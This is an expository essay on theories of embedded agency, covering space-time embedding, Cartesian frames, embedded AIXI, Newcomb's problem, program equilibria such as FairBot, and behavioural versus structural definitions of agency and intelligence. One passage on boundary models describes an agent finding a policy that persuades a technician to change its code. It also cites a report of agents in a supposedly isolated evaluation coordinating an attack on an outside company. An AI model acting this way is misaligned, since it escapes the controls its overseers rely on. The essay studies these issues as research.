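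Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of l cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting pattern whose heart has the longest expected survival, and such a pattern may have to detect and avoid gliders. A glider that hits the cells storing the agent's memory or doing its calculations changes what the agent remembers or how it decides.

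According to Orseau and Ring, AIXI can't predict even in principle that people will update its source code, and it can't predict or control its effects on the device that runs it. But AIXI can consider an environment that ignores all actions and gives no reward once a forklift has hit the cabinet holding its hardware. This models the rewards correctly when the hardware is destroyed, but AIXI still plans as though an intact agent would keep choosing the best action from the true history. To represent an altered memory, a modeller would have to put the altered agent into the environment and disconnect the original. Space-time embedding represents both destroyed hardware and altered memory directly, as changes to p.

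Embedding the agent in its environment also makes its value depend on its program, not just its policy. Two programs with the same policy occupy the grid differently, so the same glider may break one and miss the other. A lookup table for that policy may not fit into l bits. The environment's response can also depend directly on the agent's code. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore match all the others in every environment, even in the long run.

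The definition leaves the modeller to decide what the agent is after the first step. The symbol pₜ refers to whichever part of the world the utility function depends on, which could be the original square, a pattern that drifts across the grid, or the whole grid. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that the framework relies on a super-intelligent designer who stands outside the world and selects the agent to put in it. This designer knows what would follow from each starting program, and so has the kind of map that Emmy lacks. Orseau and Ring have in effect put the designer in Alexei's position, but with only one move to make.

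### Drawing the boundary in more than one place

Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* keep the boundary between agent and environment but allow it to be drawn in different places in the same world. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the agent's set of options, E is the environment's, and the function · assigns a world a · e to each pair (a, e). If A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix.

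For example, suppose someone can press the button on the one-button lamp at most twice. The lamp starts dark, and the power may be on or off.

| | Power on | Power off |
|---|---|---|
| No press | dark | dark |
| One press | lit | dark |
| Two presses | dark | dark |

The first and third rows are identical, so they represent the same choice as far as these worlds are concerned. The *biextensional collapse* of a frame merges all identical rows and all identical columns. Here it leaves a matrix with two rows:

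| | Power on | Power off |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of presses | dark | dark |
| Odd number of presses | lit | dark |

Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses are the same apart from the names of the options. This resembles behavioural equivalence and, like it, depends on how much an observer can see. Suppose the lamp is machine C, which logs every press while it has power, and the worlds include the log. With the power on, two presses lead to "dark, two entries" and no press leads to "dark, empty log", so the rows differ and the frame no longer collapses.

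Now leave the power on, and let Anna and Ben each press the button once or not at all. If we treat them as a team, the agent has four options and the environment has only one. The team can make sure that the lamp is lit, and it can also make sure that it is dark. If we treat Anna as the agent, Ben becomes part of the environment:

| | Ben doesn't press | Ben presses |
|---|---|---|
| Anna doesn't press | dark | lit |
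| Anna presses | lit | dark |

Anna can't guarantee either result. Both frames use the same function from Anna's and Ben's choices to a state of the lamp, and they differ only in which choices belong to the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues call the move from the team to Anna "externalizing" and define a reverse operation, "internalizing". A modeller can likewise count a robot's memory chip as part of the robot or as part of its environment. If the chip is part of the environment, the frame can have a column in which the chip fails.

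Cartesian frames have no built-in inputs, outputs or time steps. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant defines inputs in terms of the agent's options. An agent that can't see the weather can take an umbrella or leave it at home. An agent that can see the weather can also choose to take it only if it rains, or only if the sun shines. In general, an agent observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following one when the fact is true and the other when it is false.

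It follows that an agent can't both observe and control the same fact, provided the environment has at least one option. Suppose option a guarantees that the lamp is lit and option b guarantees that it is dark. An agent that could also observe whether the lamp is lit would need the option "b if the lamp is lit, otherwise a". That option would make the lamp dark if it is lit and lit if it is dark, which is impossible.

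A Cartesian frame can describe the five-and-ten problem with two rows and one column, which makes the better row obvious. But the modeller has to fill in the row that the agent doesn't choose, so the frame starts with the map from actions to outcomes that Emmy would have to work out. Garrabrant presents the separation of agent and environment as a high-level approximation with known limitations. Frames let a modeller compare several such approximations of one world, but they don't derive the options from a physical description of that world.

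### AIXI in a world that contains agents like it

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* observes that if an environment contains a second AIXI agent, the first agent's hypotheses do not include the true environment. This is because an algorithm can approximate the probabilities in each of AIXI's hypotheses from below, with increasingly accurate estimates, but no algorithm can do this for AIXI itself.

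AIXI's predictions still come with a guarantee, even if every hypothesis is false. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^−20, AIXI's probability for any sequence of percepts is at least 2^−20 times the probability under that hypothesis. AIXI's total prediction error, measured in bits, therefore exceeds the hypothesis's error by at most 20. But according to *Embedded Agency*, the known results about how well AIXI *acts* require the true environment to be among the hypotheses.

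Wyeth and Hutter investigate the most direct way to embed AIXI. Their *joint AIXI* predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, with the same kind of universal prior that AIXI uses for percepts alone. The agent's own actions become evidence about the world, because hypotheses that predicted them gain weight.

Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter test it on an environment that returns each action as the next percept. Ordinary AIXI gives this environment some prior weight w, so the probability it assigns to every percept copying the action never falls below w, however long the run. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for joint AIXI this probability falls to 0 for some infinite sequence of actions, although a person would notice the copying almost immediately.

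The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and no program can generate the sequence the adversary uses. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice. They also prove that if joint AIXI rescales its predictions so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1, it learns to predict every deterministic environment in its class that keeps responding, whatever the actions are. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but they have not settled the question.

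Wyeth and Hutter prefer an earlier repair, *reflective AIXI*, which gives the agent and its environments access to the same "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about machines that can consult it. These agents can then appear in each other's hypotheses. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter regard its treatment of self-improvement as an open question.

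### When the boundary is a good approximation

A defender of boundary models can accept these results and reply that many agents have a reliable channel. A chess program's memory rarely fails during a game, and no legal move rewrites its code. If its designers trust the channel, they can give the program the map from moves to positions, and the five-and-ten problem does not arise.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and, whatever policy the agent follows, the probability that anything bypasses the channel during a run is at most ε. The boundary model is right about everything until then, so its value for each policy is wrong by at most ε. If one policy's value in the model exceeds another's by more than 2ε, the first policy is actually better. With ε = 0.001, few designers would need another model.

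The difficulty is that this must hold whatever policy the agent follows. Engineers can measure how often memory fails in ordinary use. But an agent that searches for policies with high value may find one that opens a new path, for example by persuading a technician to change its code. The channel may then be almost certain to fail under the policy the agent selects, and failure rates under other policies are poor evidence about that one. Real systems have left their intended channels. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face.

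If designers know about an extra path, they can add it to the interface, as leakage contracts do for a processor's timing. They need an ontological model to search for unlisted paths, because they have to examine the machine, its network and the people around it.

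## When does it matter how an agent reaches its decision?

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor has gone away, and 99% of its past predictions were right.

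The usual model of an environment receives an action and nothing else. The contents of the opaque box are then a fixed fact about the environment:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, so it is the better action whenever the box is equally likely to be full in both rows.

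A second model gives the environment the agent's policy as well as its action. Let p be the probability with which the policy takes one box, and let f(p) be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box for such a policy. The expected payoff is

V = 1,000,000 · f(p) + 1,000 · (1 − p).

If f(1) = 0.99 and f(0) = 0.01, an agent that always takes one box earns $990,000 on average, and an agent that always takes both earns $11,000 on average.

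In this model, the function f is a complete description of the predictor, who might scan brains, run a copy of the agent's code or interview its friends. In the general formula for histories, μ(o | ha) becomes μ(o | ha, π), so the environment's response can depend on the agent's policy. Two agents with the same policy still have the same value in every such environment, so the value of an agent passes the invariance test. The model still doesn't describe the inner structure of the agent or the predictor.

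### What causal decision theorists object to

Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it causes, and they take both boxes. They can accept the $990,000 and $11,000 figures. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a binding commitment to take one box, provided it took effect before the prediction. Causal decision theorists object that the second model evaluates the choice as if it could still vary an input that the predictor has already used. By the moment of choice, the predictor has finished, and nothing the agent does can change what is in the box. On this view, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, one-boxers end up richer only because the predictor rewards irrationality.

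Yudkowsky and Soares defend a rival, *functional decision theory*. An agent following this theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would give the best outcome. An accurate predictor must have computed the same function, just as two calculators far apart give the same answer to the same sum. The agent therefore reasons that if its decision were different, the prediction would have been different too, and it takes one box.

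So the two sides can agree on V and still disagree about whether a decision sets the action or the policy. A behavioural model can represent either answer, but it can't show which is correct.

A record of past choices is also not enough to establish that an environment responds to policies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary disease in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Smoking is harmless and gives pleasure worth $1,000, while avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A table of who smoked and who died would look much like a table of who took both boxes and who got little money. But committing people in advance to refuse cigarettes would save nobody, while committing them to take one box would fill the boxes. Before choosing the model, someone has to vary the policy or know how the correlation arises.

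### Fair problems

Suppose an eccentric pays $1,000,000 to every agent whose source code has an even number of characters. Two programs with the same policy can receive different amounts, and a programmer can win the money by adding a space to an odd-length program. Only an ontological model of the agent can describe this problem. Orseau and Ring's environment, which pays every agent except one, poses the same kind of problem.

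Few people would blame a decision theory for losing such a game. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Yudkowsky's earlier term was "decision-determined", meaning that payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on why. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense because the payoff doesn't depend on how an agent comes to take one box.

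A causal decision theorist can reply that this definition of fairness favours the theory it is used to defend. If a fair problem is one whose payoffs depend only on what the agent does after the boxes are closed, Newcomb's problem is unfair and losing it proves nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents don't control which decision procedure they run but do control which action they output. That is true, but the two-boxer objected that the agent doesn't control a prediction made yesterday, and they assume that in the relevant sense it does. The argument from fairness therefore can't settle the dispute on its own.

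Fairness is also a stricter condition than the invariance test. A mind reader might pay $1,000,000 to agents who *would* take both boxes if they ever faced Newcomb's problem. The payment depends only on the agent's policy, but Yudkowsky and Soares count it as unfair because it depends on what the agent would do in a different dilemma.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a harder case in a footnote. An environment contains a copy of an agent called Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. If the copy goes left, any other agent can win by going right. Fiona can't win, because if her procedure chose right, the copy would go right too. The environment never inspects her code, and its payoffs are an ordinary function of the action, but the game still seems rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares say it remains unclear how to turn a problem that is unfair to one decision theory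 into an equivalent problem for another. As in the five-and-ten problem, the difficulty is finding every place where the world depends on the agent.

Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, raises the same question with the example of someone who punches every agent that uses a certain decision theory and pays the others $1 million. Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, replies that most people would want the situation to be "a function of your behavior", but that he doesn't think this is enough.

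### Learning when the environment responds to the policy

A company wants to know whether its self-driving cars should drive carefully, so each day it picks a careful or an aggressive style at random. Other drivers can't tell which style the cars are using that day. Careful days turn out better, so the company makes every car drive carefully. Once other drivers learn this, they start cutting the cars off, and journeys take far longer than the experiment suggested.

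Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use this example to introduce decision processes in which rewards and transitions depend on the agent's current action probabilities as well as on its action. Their version of Newcomb's problem puts 5 in the transparent box and, with probability p, 10 in the opaque one, where p is again the probability of taking one box. The average rewards are

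one box: 10p; both boxes: 10p + 5; the policy as a whole: 5 + 5p.

The best policy is p = 1, which earns 10.

A *value-based* learner estimates the reward that follows each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. Suppose it starts out taking one box almost every time. It earns about 10 when it takes one box and about 15 when it occasionally takes both, so it shifts towards taking both. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the average reward for each action falls, but taking both always earns 5 more on average. The learner settles on taking both and earns 5.

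Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. A value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that its value estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing only the actions it estimates to be best. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stops experimenting early can keep taking one box, because it never finds out what taking both would have paid.

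The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process describes the problem if the predictor foresees each action with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. The average reward then depends only on the action, and a standard learner can discover that taking only one box earns more.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In "Death in Damascus", Death goes to whichever city he predicts the agent will choose, and the agent survives only if it is in the other one. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of its random draw, and the agent gets 10 for surviving. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability q, it earns 20q(1 − q) on average, which is highest at q = 1/2. This is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that always gives most of its probability to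 the action with the highest estimate can't converge to an even split, so it can't converge to any policy.

Learners that turn their estimates into smoothly varying probabilities do better. In a variant where being caught in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three, and simulated learners of this type reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which such learners move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come near it, and prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

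These problems arise when an agent assigns values to actions but the environment responds to policies. Bell and colleagues suggest estimating the value of whole policies instead, though they leave open how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) addresses the problem with a small agent that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward its uncertain model allows. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) similarly widen the interface by letting environments simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other circumstances.

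### Programs that read each other

Two programs can each be both an agent and a predictor of the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets players submit programs that can read each other's source code. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the two source codes are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

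The same method works for any finite game. Each program plays its part in an agreed outcome if all the texts match, and otherwise helps to punish whoever deviated. Tennenholtz proves that this can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

The comparison's weakness is that it treats programs as text files. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Oesterheld describes two people who independently write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Their programs defect against each other.

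Filan notices that these two programs are not behaviourally equivalent, even though they express the same idea. Each program takes a text as input, and it cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. A definition of "depends only on behaviour" therefore has to deal with behaviour that itself depends on text, and Oesterheld says that he and his co-authors use a recursive definition partly for this reason.

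### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program can reason about what its opponent will do instead of comparing its source code with the opponent's. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies *FairBot*, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

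When two FairBots play each other, each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Löb's theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5, but here it leads both programs to cooperate. Let the two programs have different source code, and let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The first program cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable. Peano arithmetic can prove both facts by examining the code.
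2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate, so "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B". Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

The two programs don't need identical source code for the argument to work. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, under certain conditions, use different systems of axioms. However, the outcome does depend on what each program does when it finds no proof. If each program cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent defects, the same five steps with "defects" in place of "cooperates" show that both defect.

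FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and get the payoff of 4. *PrudentBot* corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with CooperateBot.

The original FairBot is not strictly a program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. A version that searches only proofs of up to k symbols is a program, and two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how large k must be in a specific system of axioms. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have checked the theory of such limited programs with the proof assistant Lean.

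### The same behaviour without a short proof

Another program, which could be called SearchBot, checks every proof in Peano arithmetic of up to m symbols. It defects if one of them proves that 0 = 1, and otherwise it cooperates. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, SearchBot cooperates with every opponent and so has the same policy as CooperateBot.

FairBot with limit k needs only a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. To prove that SearchBot cooperates, FairBot must prove that no contradiction can be derived in Peano arithmetic in m symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest proof of this grows at least as fast as a fixed power of m. If m is large enough compared with k, FairBot finds no proof within its limit and defects. CooperateBot gets 3 and SearchBot gets 0, so FairBot's treatment of its opponents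 fails the invariance test.

The original FairBot, with no limit, would treat the two alike. If a deterministic program halts and returns "cooperate", the record of its run can serve as a proof that it does. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as "two sides of the same coin". Barasz and colleagues allow a wider class of agents, in which each agent is a formula of arithmetic and cooperates if the formula is true. Some of these formulas are true but unprovable, so even the unlimited FairBot cannot prove that the corresponding agents cooperate.

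SearchBot is contrived, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the same obstacle for large neural networks in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). Such networks are easy to run, but it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about their output.

### Running the opponent

A program that ran its opponent and copied the result would never finish against itself, because each simulation would start another. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move.

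Suppose an opponent cooperates with this program with probability c. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. A player in this Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting, so the opponent's expected payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

This increases with c as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε = 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 1.3 and one that always cooperates gets 3.

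The formula contains only c, so the opponent's text and the length of any proof about it are irrelevant. The simulating program cooperates with both SearchBot and CooperateBot, although it has to wait for SearchBot to finish. If the program had a time limit, the opponent's running time would become part of the behaviour it responds to. The program also relies on the opponent being unable to tell a simulation from the real game, since otherwise the opponent could cooperate only in simulations.

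The three programs depend on their opponents in three ways:

| Program | What it responds to | A reworded copy of itself | SearchBot, with m far above k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's program | text | defects | defects |
| FairBot with a large limit k | provable behaviour | cooperates | defects |
| Oesterheld's program | behaviour | cooperates | cooperates |

Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that FairBot and the simulating program also cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that the simulating program cooperates if its cooperation is provable. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can then prove that the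 simulating program cooperates. Tennenholtz's program defects against both FairBot and the simulating program.

### What ignoring the text costs

Programs that respond only to behaviour can't sustain every outcome that programs comparing text can. With three players, a program that simulates each of its two opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. For ε below 1/2 this is more than one, and the simulations can multiply forever. Simulating one opponent at random doesn't always help. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may only be punishing an earlier defection by player 3, so player 1 doesn't know whom to punish.

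Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game to simulate. Each program simulates every program, including itself, on the sequence with its first numbers removed. This places the simulated programs in earlier rounds, so the process ends. Each program can then determine who defected first. With shared randomness, these programs can sustain any payoffs that Tennenholtz's method can, provided each player gets strictly more than it could secure against hostile opponents. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs, under their definition, can match his result for every game. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes those programs can sustain.

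Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents, such as the answers to black-box queries or the fact that both belong to the same model family. In their framework, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. If the distribution always identifies the opponent's program with certainty, the framework reduces to Tennenholtz's setting. If the distribution is the same whichever program the opponent submits, a program can only choose an action in the ordinary game, and both players again defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

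## Is being an agent a matter of behaviour or of inner structure?

Under the formulas so far, anything with a policy is an agent, including a thermostat and even a broken thermostat that always heats. Most people reserve the word for things that pursue goals, but they disagree about whether pursuing a goal depends on what a system does or on what happens inside it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances an observer can take to predict what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, the observer uses the laws of physics and the system's composition. From the *design stance*, the observer relies on what the system was designed to do. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. For Dennett, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful way to understand it.

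*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain it. For a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple a description as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching through future moves. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of the network than a mechanical one, which is a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

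### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* description gives the probability of each output directly, as a function of the history. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best achieves it. Let x be the inputs that an observer has seen and y the outputs. The two kinds of description give the outputs the probabilities

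D = Σ w(d) · P(y | x, d), summed over devices d,

G = Σ w(u) · P(y | x, u), summed over goals u,

where the weights w are the observer's prior probabilities. If the observer initially considers both kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = G / (D + G).

The test case is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations, which allow about 10^14 deterministic rules. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and takes a best move except for occasional errors, which occur at an unknown rate.

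Each kind of description gives a relatively high probability to a different pattern. The device formula gives a move a probability of 1/4 the first time a situation occurs, 2/5 the second time if the triangle repeats the move, 3/6 the third time, and so on, so repetition soon becomes probable. The agent formula gives a probability of 1/(T + 1) to a run of T moves if each is the only best move towards a given balloon, even if no situation recurs.

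The table shows the results as costs. A cost is the negative natural logarithm of D or G, so lower is better.

| What the triangle does | Device cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
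| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the odds in favour of an agent are e^(18.2 − 11.3), or roughly 1,000 to 1. The detour to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's path because the balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule. The change of direction counts as an agent's only if the observer allows agents to switch goals. Otherwise, its agent cost is 92.1 and the device description is more probable. Neither description fits the random moves well, but the device description is more probable, at 0.92.

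For a fixed observer, P(agent | x, y) depends only on the history, so a lookup table that makes the same moves as a planner gets the same probability of being an agent. Different observers may get different probabilities, partly because they treat computing time differently. If an observer ignores computing time, a device description can consist of a general planner together with a goal. This description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner, so the odds in favour of an agent stay bounded however much behaviour is observed. Penalising devices for their computing time removes this limit, but almost everything may then look like an agent, because agents are still not penalised for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

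### Scoring an agent by its results

Instead of asking whether a system is an agent, one can ask how good an agent it is. After reviewing definitions by psychologists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π earns on average, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that behaves like μ.

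Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32, or about 0.116. An agent that earns 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second scores only about 0.094, although its rewards add up to more.

These lengths depend on the programming language. In a language that swapped them, the second agent would score higher, 0.141 to 0.041. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the exact score in the limit, so building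 a test from the formula is not straightforward.

The score passes the invariance test because V depends only on the behaviour of the agent and the environment, and K is a minimum over all programs with the same behaviour, like the smallest possible number of states for the lamp.

Critics may want a definition of intelligence to mention inner abilities, such as the reasoning, planning and abstract thinking listed in a statement signed by 52 experts. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition includes these abilities implicitly, since an agent without them would do worse in some environments. They regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and other abilities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect. They add that if a system had no goal to apply its intelligence to, that intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

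This is a good answer to critics who value planning because it improves results, but it does not answer those who think two systems with identical results could differ in intelligence.

### The lookup-table objection

The philosopher Ned Block is a critic of this second kind. In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block criticises a version of the test that counts a system as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that meets this condition and, in his view, has no intelligence at all.

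Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. Imagine that a large team of programmers lists all those in which the second speaker replies sensibly, perhaps by writing what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and so on. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand.

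Aunt Bertha and the machine behave the same in a one-hour conversation, which makes them the kind of pair sought in the invariance test. If one is intelligent and the other is not, no definition based on the interface can be right. The Legg–Hutter measure can't separate such a pair either, because a table of an agent's actions gets the same score as the agent. Someone who only wants to measure results can accept this.

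Block does not require intelligent systems to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for their journals but turn out to process information quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, such as looking up stored replies, is not intelligent, whatever behaviour it produces. He admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing is required for intelligence.

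Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a more specific inner condition for a related concept in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that searches through moves is an optimizer, but a table of its moves is not. AlphaGo's policy network shows how this definition can differ from Dennett's. "It wants to win at Go" describes the network well, but the network is an optimizer only if its layers carry out some kind of search that nobody programmed into them, and watching it play isn't enough to tell whether they do.

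### How large the table would have to be

Block estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 meaningful ones. The machine would need to handle 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that this doesn't matter, because a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence.

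In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that the machine is logically possible but argues, on statistical and physical grounds, that a short conversation is enough to rule it out in practice.

Suppose a judge picks k conversations at random from all possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly in more than 75% of them. If the machine could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance of this result would be less than e^(−k/16). For k = 100 this is about 1 in 500, and for k = 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. The judge can therefore draw a conclusion about conversations that never took place.

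A machine that relies on memory needs a stored reply for each conversation it can handle. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^n different texts of n characters. To find an upper limit on a machine's memory, Shieber divides the observable universe into cubes with sides of 10^−35 metres and assumes that each stores one bit. This gives at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. There are more than 10^201 texts of 670 characters, so a universe full of memory could not hold even one bit for each. A text of this length has about 140 words and takes less than a minute to say.

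The result hardly changes if the estimate of storage capacity is wrong. If 10^1200 bits could be stored, the judge would need about 4,000 characters, or 800 words, which is less than five minutes of talk. A different physical argument, which limits information by surface area instead of volume, lowers the storage limit to about 10^120 bits and the text needed to 400 characters.

Block had anticipated a condition on size. He considered amending the definition to require that a system respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, and said that anyone who adds this concedes his point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. Shieber agrees that it is, but the judge does not have to open the machine to check it, since physics limits the size of any machine that could be in the room. The invariance test compares all realizations of a behaviour, including ones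 that could never exist. If we compare only machines that fit into the universe, Block's lookup table is excluded.

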